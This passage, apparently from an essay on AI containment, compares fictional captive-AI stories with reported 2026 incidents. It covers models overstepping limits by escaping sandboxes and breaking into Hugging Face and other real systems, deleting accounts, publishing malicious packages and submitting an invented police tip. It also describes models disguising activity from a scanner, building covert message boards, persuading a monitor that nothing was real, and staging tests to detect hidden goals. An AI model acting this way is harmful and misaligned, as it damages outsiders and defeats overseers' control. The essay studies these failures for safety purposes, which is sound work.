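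One reader complained that Nolan was too foolish to be believable, and that the story's poor arguments about containment would mislead outsiders. Super AGI replied that Nolan stands for an ordinary person who knows little about AI. Both have a point. A company would not choose Nolan as a gatekeeper, so his gullibility shows little about trained staff. But he wasn't supposed to be a gatekeeper. The military had isolated the AI from every network but apparently hadn't considered that a stranger might walk up to the back door.

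### Reasons that would hold outside a story

With the dramatic reasons removed, some of the failures still look realistic, though not equally so.

The paper cut illustrates a real difficulty for deceivers, because the captive brings in things they didn't build and may not know about. Pike brought a cut, and Number Six brought an expectation about time zones. An AI would bring whatever it learned in training, which nobody can list in full. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* describes a statistical version of the paper cut, in which a superintelligence checks whether a billion stock market trades look like the work of real traders. This test doesn't depend on a lucky accident, but only a very capable system with a wide view of the world could run it.

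How much a flaw matters depends on how long the deception has to last. Gerber's hospital and the television report in *Fallout* both fooled their targets for long enough to get the secret, and even the deception in *The Prisoner* came within a sentence or two of succeeding. Short tests work better in these stories than the endings suggest, but deceptions used as prisons do much worse. "Ship in a Bottle" is the exception, and it relies on having a computer that can imitate a galaxy and on nobody wanting anything from the captive.

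Rick's false recipe is probably the most realistic failure, even though it comes from the silliest story. A system only needs to suspect that its world is fake and have a reason to mislead whoever might be watching. The captors then see exactly what they hoped to see. They can protect themselves by asking only for things they can check safely, such as the code to unlock a phone. But a false victory is supposed to reveal what a system wants, and nobody has a similar way to check that.

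Some of these leaks are more plausible than others. The AI in *The Failure* takes control of a reader in 187 seconds, which is a horror-story device, and no experiment on persuasion has found anything like it. The escapes in *Ex Machina* and "Crystal Nights" could happen without superhuman persuasion or exotic physics. In *Ex Machina*, a person inside the test has the power to open a real door. In "Crystal Nights", the owner wants real results and provides real instruments. These two stories suggest that anyone staging an escape should ensure that nobody and nothing in the scene can cause a real one.

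People can misread the result even when no AI is involved. The SS officer in *36 Hours* believed the evidence that suited him, and Portillo's board counted two deaths as progress. Organisations make such mistakes about ordinary products, and a company under pressure to release a model could easily make them about the result of a false victory.

Fiction can also affect a real test directly, because language models learn from plot summaries, scripts and arguments about films. A model may recognise a staged victory as a familiar plot, in which the prisoner looks for the paper cut. It may also act out the prisoner's part even if it has no desire to escape. A company testing a language model won't have the advantage Gerber had in *36 Hours*, where Pike didn't know the story.

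## The real escapes of 2026 compared with the stories

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which their models got out of a test or training environment, or acted on real systems they should have left alone. None of these cases involved a staged victory, but in several a model mistook the real internet for a simulation. The false-victory plan relies on the opposite mistake, in which an AI takes a simulation for the real world.

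### Doing more than the task required

The first case to become public was a test described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. Testers told an early version of the model to try to escape from a locked-down computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and the message revealed the escape immediately. Then, without being asked, the model posted details of how it had got out on several obscure but public websites, apparently to show that it had succeeded.

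Such attempts to get round restrictions were rare, making up under 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card. That could still be almost 100 in every million outputs, and Anthropic urged the organisations with early access not to leave the model unmonitored.

OpenAI's first case involved the research model that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the result only to the company's internal messaging, but it followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit on a public website. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its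 sandbox, found one and submitted its entry.

OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and told the user it was doing so.

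OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each step may look acceptable on its own. In replays of the earlier failures, the new safeguards missed only minor ones, and OpenAI restored limited access.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. A day later it disclosed something much worse.

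ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off to measure the model's full ability. In July, agents taking this and other security tests escaped the sandbox and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and broke into it between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of this to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes it as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests.

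There had been warnings since May. On 8 May an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept trying and attacked an internal service that many agents shared. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on that service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they had a working message board.

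By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the same service, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm went off. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline and blocked the routes it knew about. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and agents escaped again the next day.

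OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after that escape and nearly eight weeks after agents first got online. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and began containing them.

The software flaw that let the agents out was previously unknown, so OpenAI could hardly have fixed it in advance. The missed warnings are harder to excuse. People saw the message board and the forbidden connections, but the managers in charge of incident response didn't understand what they meant. OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some early signals. It had also trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed. After OpenAI closed that board, agents running the model built another in a different form, which suggests that they may have learned to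 do this in training.

### A quick alarm and a slow stop

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training was working on a search task in which it should have received only stored copies of web pages. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, presumably for help with the search.

OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, about a thousand times faster than in July, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

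OpenAI stopped the run and paused all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days, under the stricter limits on internet access described earlier.

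### Real systems taken for simulated ones

The plan to make an AI think it has won works only if the AI mistakes a simulation for the real world. In tests built by Irregular, a security firm that works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, some models instead mistook the real world for a simulation.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a wrong setting gave it to them, and neither Irregular nor the AI companies realised. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that, unlike in the Hugging Face case, Anthropic's models didn't need an unknown flaw to get online.

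OpenAI (2026) reports that the invented target in one test shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the site, mistaking it for part of the simulation, and used login details it found there. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and paused the tests. It has found no damage beyond the site's own data.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and by the next had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic was able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four incidents.

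Each incident involved a different Claude model, and they reacted differently once there were signs that the target was real.

**Claude Opus 4.7** spent most of its session failing to find the flag. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target and attacked it in four runs. In the worst run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It had identified the company as real. When researchers later replayed the record and interrupted it with questions, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also answered that it had permission. When they asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

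**Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting its fictional target to install it. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a number, then for money to pay for one, and eventually found another way. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that a check on the registry "smells like the REAL internet" and that a real attack would be wrong. One step later, it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It attributed the 15 installations to scripted actors in the exercise.

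**An unreleased research model** lost its target machine when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. The model investigated at length whether the internet it could see was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

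**An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the session. Between attempts, it broke into a stranger's computer, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

### Whether the models believed it

In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. It reasoned that the models had believed, arguably reasonably, what the prompt told them. It was also cautiously encouraged that, of the three models it then knew about, only the newest had stopped. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew most of this in a much longer assessment. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

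The best evidence comes from showing other copies of Mythos 5 the results from the session, one at a time and without the surrounding context. They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the session itself, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. So the model could recognise the real internet, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from doing so.

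Researchers also replayed the session with stronger signs that the internet was real. Adding these signs just before the model settled on its plan raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

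A model's tendency to continue what it has started also seems to matter. A reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

The research model's good behaviour also looks less impressive in replays. In those starting from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure whether it would have stopped eventually.

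Anthropic describes Mythos 5's problem as biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was being dishonest. Tools for reading its internal activity hinted at doubts it hadn't expressed, but Anthropic considers those results weak. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but wrongly believed it had permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sums up the incidents by saying that the environment accidentally gave the models false information and they believed it. That summary is too simple for Mythos 5 and wrong for Opus 4.7.

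### What the mistake means for a false victory

In the stories, people who stage a false world worry that a detail as small as a paper cut will expose it. Mythos 5 had hundreds of clues that its world was real and explained nearly all of them away, which suggests that a system can hold a false belief against a great deal of contrary evidence if the belief helps it finish its task. This bias would work against anyone staging a false victory for a system with something to hide, because such a system has a reason to doubt that it has won.

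The incidents also make bad behaviour in a staged world harder to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. A system that behaves badly after a staged victory may therefore be doing so because it doesn't believe it has won.

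The earlier calculation assumed that the staging fools 90% of hostile systems and that harmless systems act badly only 5% of the time. Under those assumptions, bad behaviour raised the chance that a system was hostile from 20% to 82%. If harmless systems acted badly 31% of the time, as Opus 5 did in this quite different test, the chance would rise only to 42%.

Anthropic capture, in which a system behaves well because it suspects it is in a simulation, also works poorly here. It relies on the system expecting someone to judge its behavior, but Mythos 5 seems to have thought it was in a game where nobody could get hurt.

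Training may be part of the reason. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company thinks this may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, then went ahead on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. It used this excuse for reckless or dishonest acts in only about 0.025% of its training episodes. A developer who regularly staged false victories would give models another reason to think that apparent freedom is fake, and so to be careless if they ever actually escaped.

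### Open connections and ordinary tasks

In two other sets of cases, testers had given the models internet access on purpose.

AISI let models use the live internet in a cybersecurity exercise so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. AISI found 19 events that went beyond the exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with outside services and used a login that another company's agent had left in public, while trying to find a way into the simulated network. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the exercise began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

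In October Anthropic described unintended actions Claude had taken during tests and internal use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier ones.

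*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one submission was an invented tip to the police.

According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases that Anthropic described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Nobody had told the models to attack anything. Anthropic calls the usual motive persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of this, but people give AI systems vague instructions every day.

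### Fiction beside the record

The table compares two captives from the stories with two of the real cases.

| | Ava in *Ex Machina* | Pike in *36 Hours* | OpenAI's agents in July | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | To get free and survive | To protect the invasion plan | To get a test's answers | To find the flag |
| What the captive believed | That she was a prisoner being tested, which was true | That the war was over, which was false | That Hugging Face might have the answers | That the real internet was simulated, by its own account |
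| How the barrier failed | Caleb changed the door controls | It held, but a paper cut exposed the deception | Agents exploited an unknown software flaw | A wrong setting had left it open |
| Who noticed | Nathan, too late | Pike | Staff, who at first misjudged it | Nobody, until Anthropic's review |
| What followed | Nathan died and Caleb was locked in | The SS dismissed a correct warning | OpenAI rebuilt its containment | Anthropic changed its tests and prompts |

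The stories are least accurate about motive and attention. Fictional captives study their keepers and hide their plans, and a keeper usually notices before the end. The real models mostly ignored their keepers and wrote down what they were doing in records that nobody was reading closely. The registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but no one connected it with an AI until the review.

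The stories are more accurate about what the keepers do. OpenAI's staff saw the alarm on 27 June and let the run continue, much like the SS officer in *36 Hours*, who had the truth and dismissed it. *The Failure* has a closer parallel in the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. The second did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake.

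The captive who talks its way past a guard also has a real counterpart, although the guard was software. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Mythos 5 had no indication that this monitor would read its words. A newer monitor, designed to block escapes as they happen, catches these cases reliably.

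### A better score or freedom

Most of this evidence fits the view that the models were trying to get a better score, or at least finish a task, rather than gain freedom. OpenAI's agents broke into a company that might have had the answers. OpenAI's long-running model left its sandbox to enter a contest. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to hide evidence, in any of its four cybersecurity incidents.

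Anthropic also found some experimental support when it re-created part of the Hugging Face attack in a simulation, using a test that no model could pass honestly. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a model it had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating did so in 38% of runs.

Several of the incidents began when a task became impossible. By the earlier account of incentives, staying inside then earns nothing, so even a small chance of success outside is worth taking if the system sees no downside. The remedy would be to make giving up worth something. Anthropic tried this by replaying the research model's session with a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model gave up every time, within four steps of its target disappearing. The early Opus 4.6 had looked for such a way out of its task eight times, which suggests that it was not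 planning a life outside.

Mythos Preview doesn't fit the score theory well, because nobody had offered it a reward for publishing the details of its escape. It may have been overdoing the demonstration its testers had asked for.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI that wants a score may still seize power to get it. Omohundro argued that resources help with almost any goal, and OpenAI's agents collected administrator rights, other people's logins and one another's help to pass a test. Mythos 5 looked for money. These systems may have had no use for any of this after the task was over, but that didn't make Hugging Face's servers any safer.

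Stronger systems may also have different goals. Anthropic warns that future incidents may have other causes, and that more capable models may get round its monitors or behave better when they recognise a test. The known cases can't settle this, because they include only what people found. A model that had the goal of escaping and hid it well would be the hardest to find. Anthropic's search of 481 million records makes a large number of crude escapes unlikely, but Anthropic looked first for signs of internet access and then relied on Claude to judge the results.

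So far, greater ability hasn't reliably made models more likely to try to break out. In simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to better training environments but hasn't confirmed the cause. It is also cautious about ranking models by these tests, partly because the tasks really are simulated, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct.
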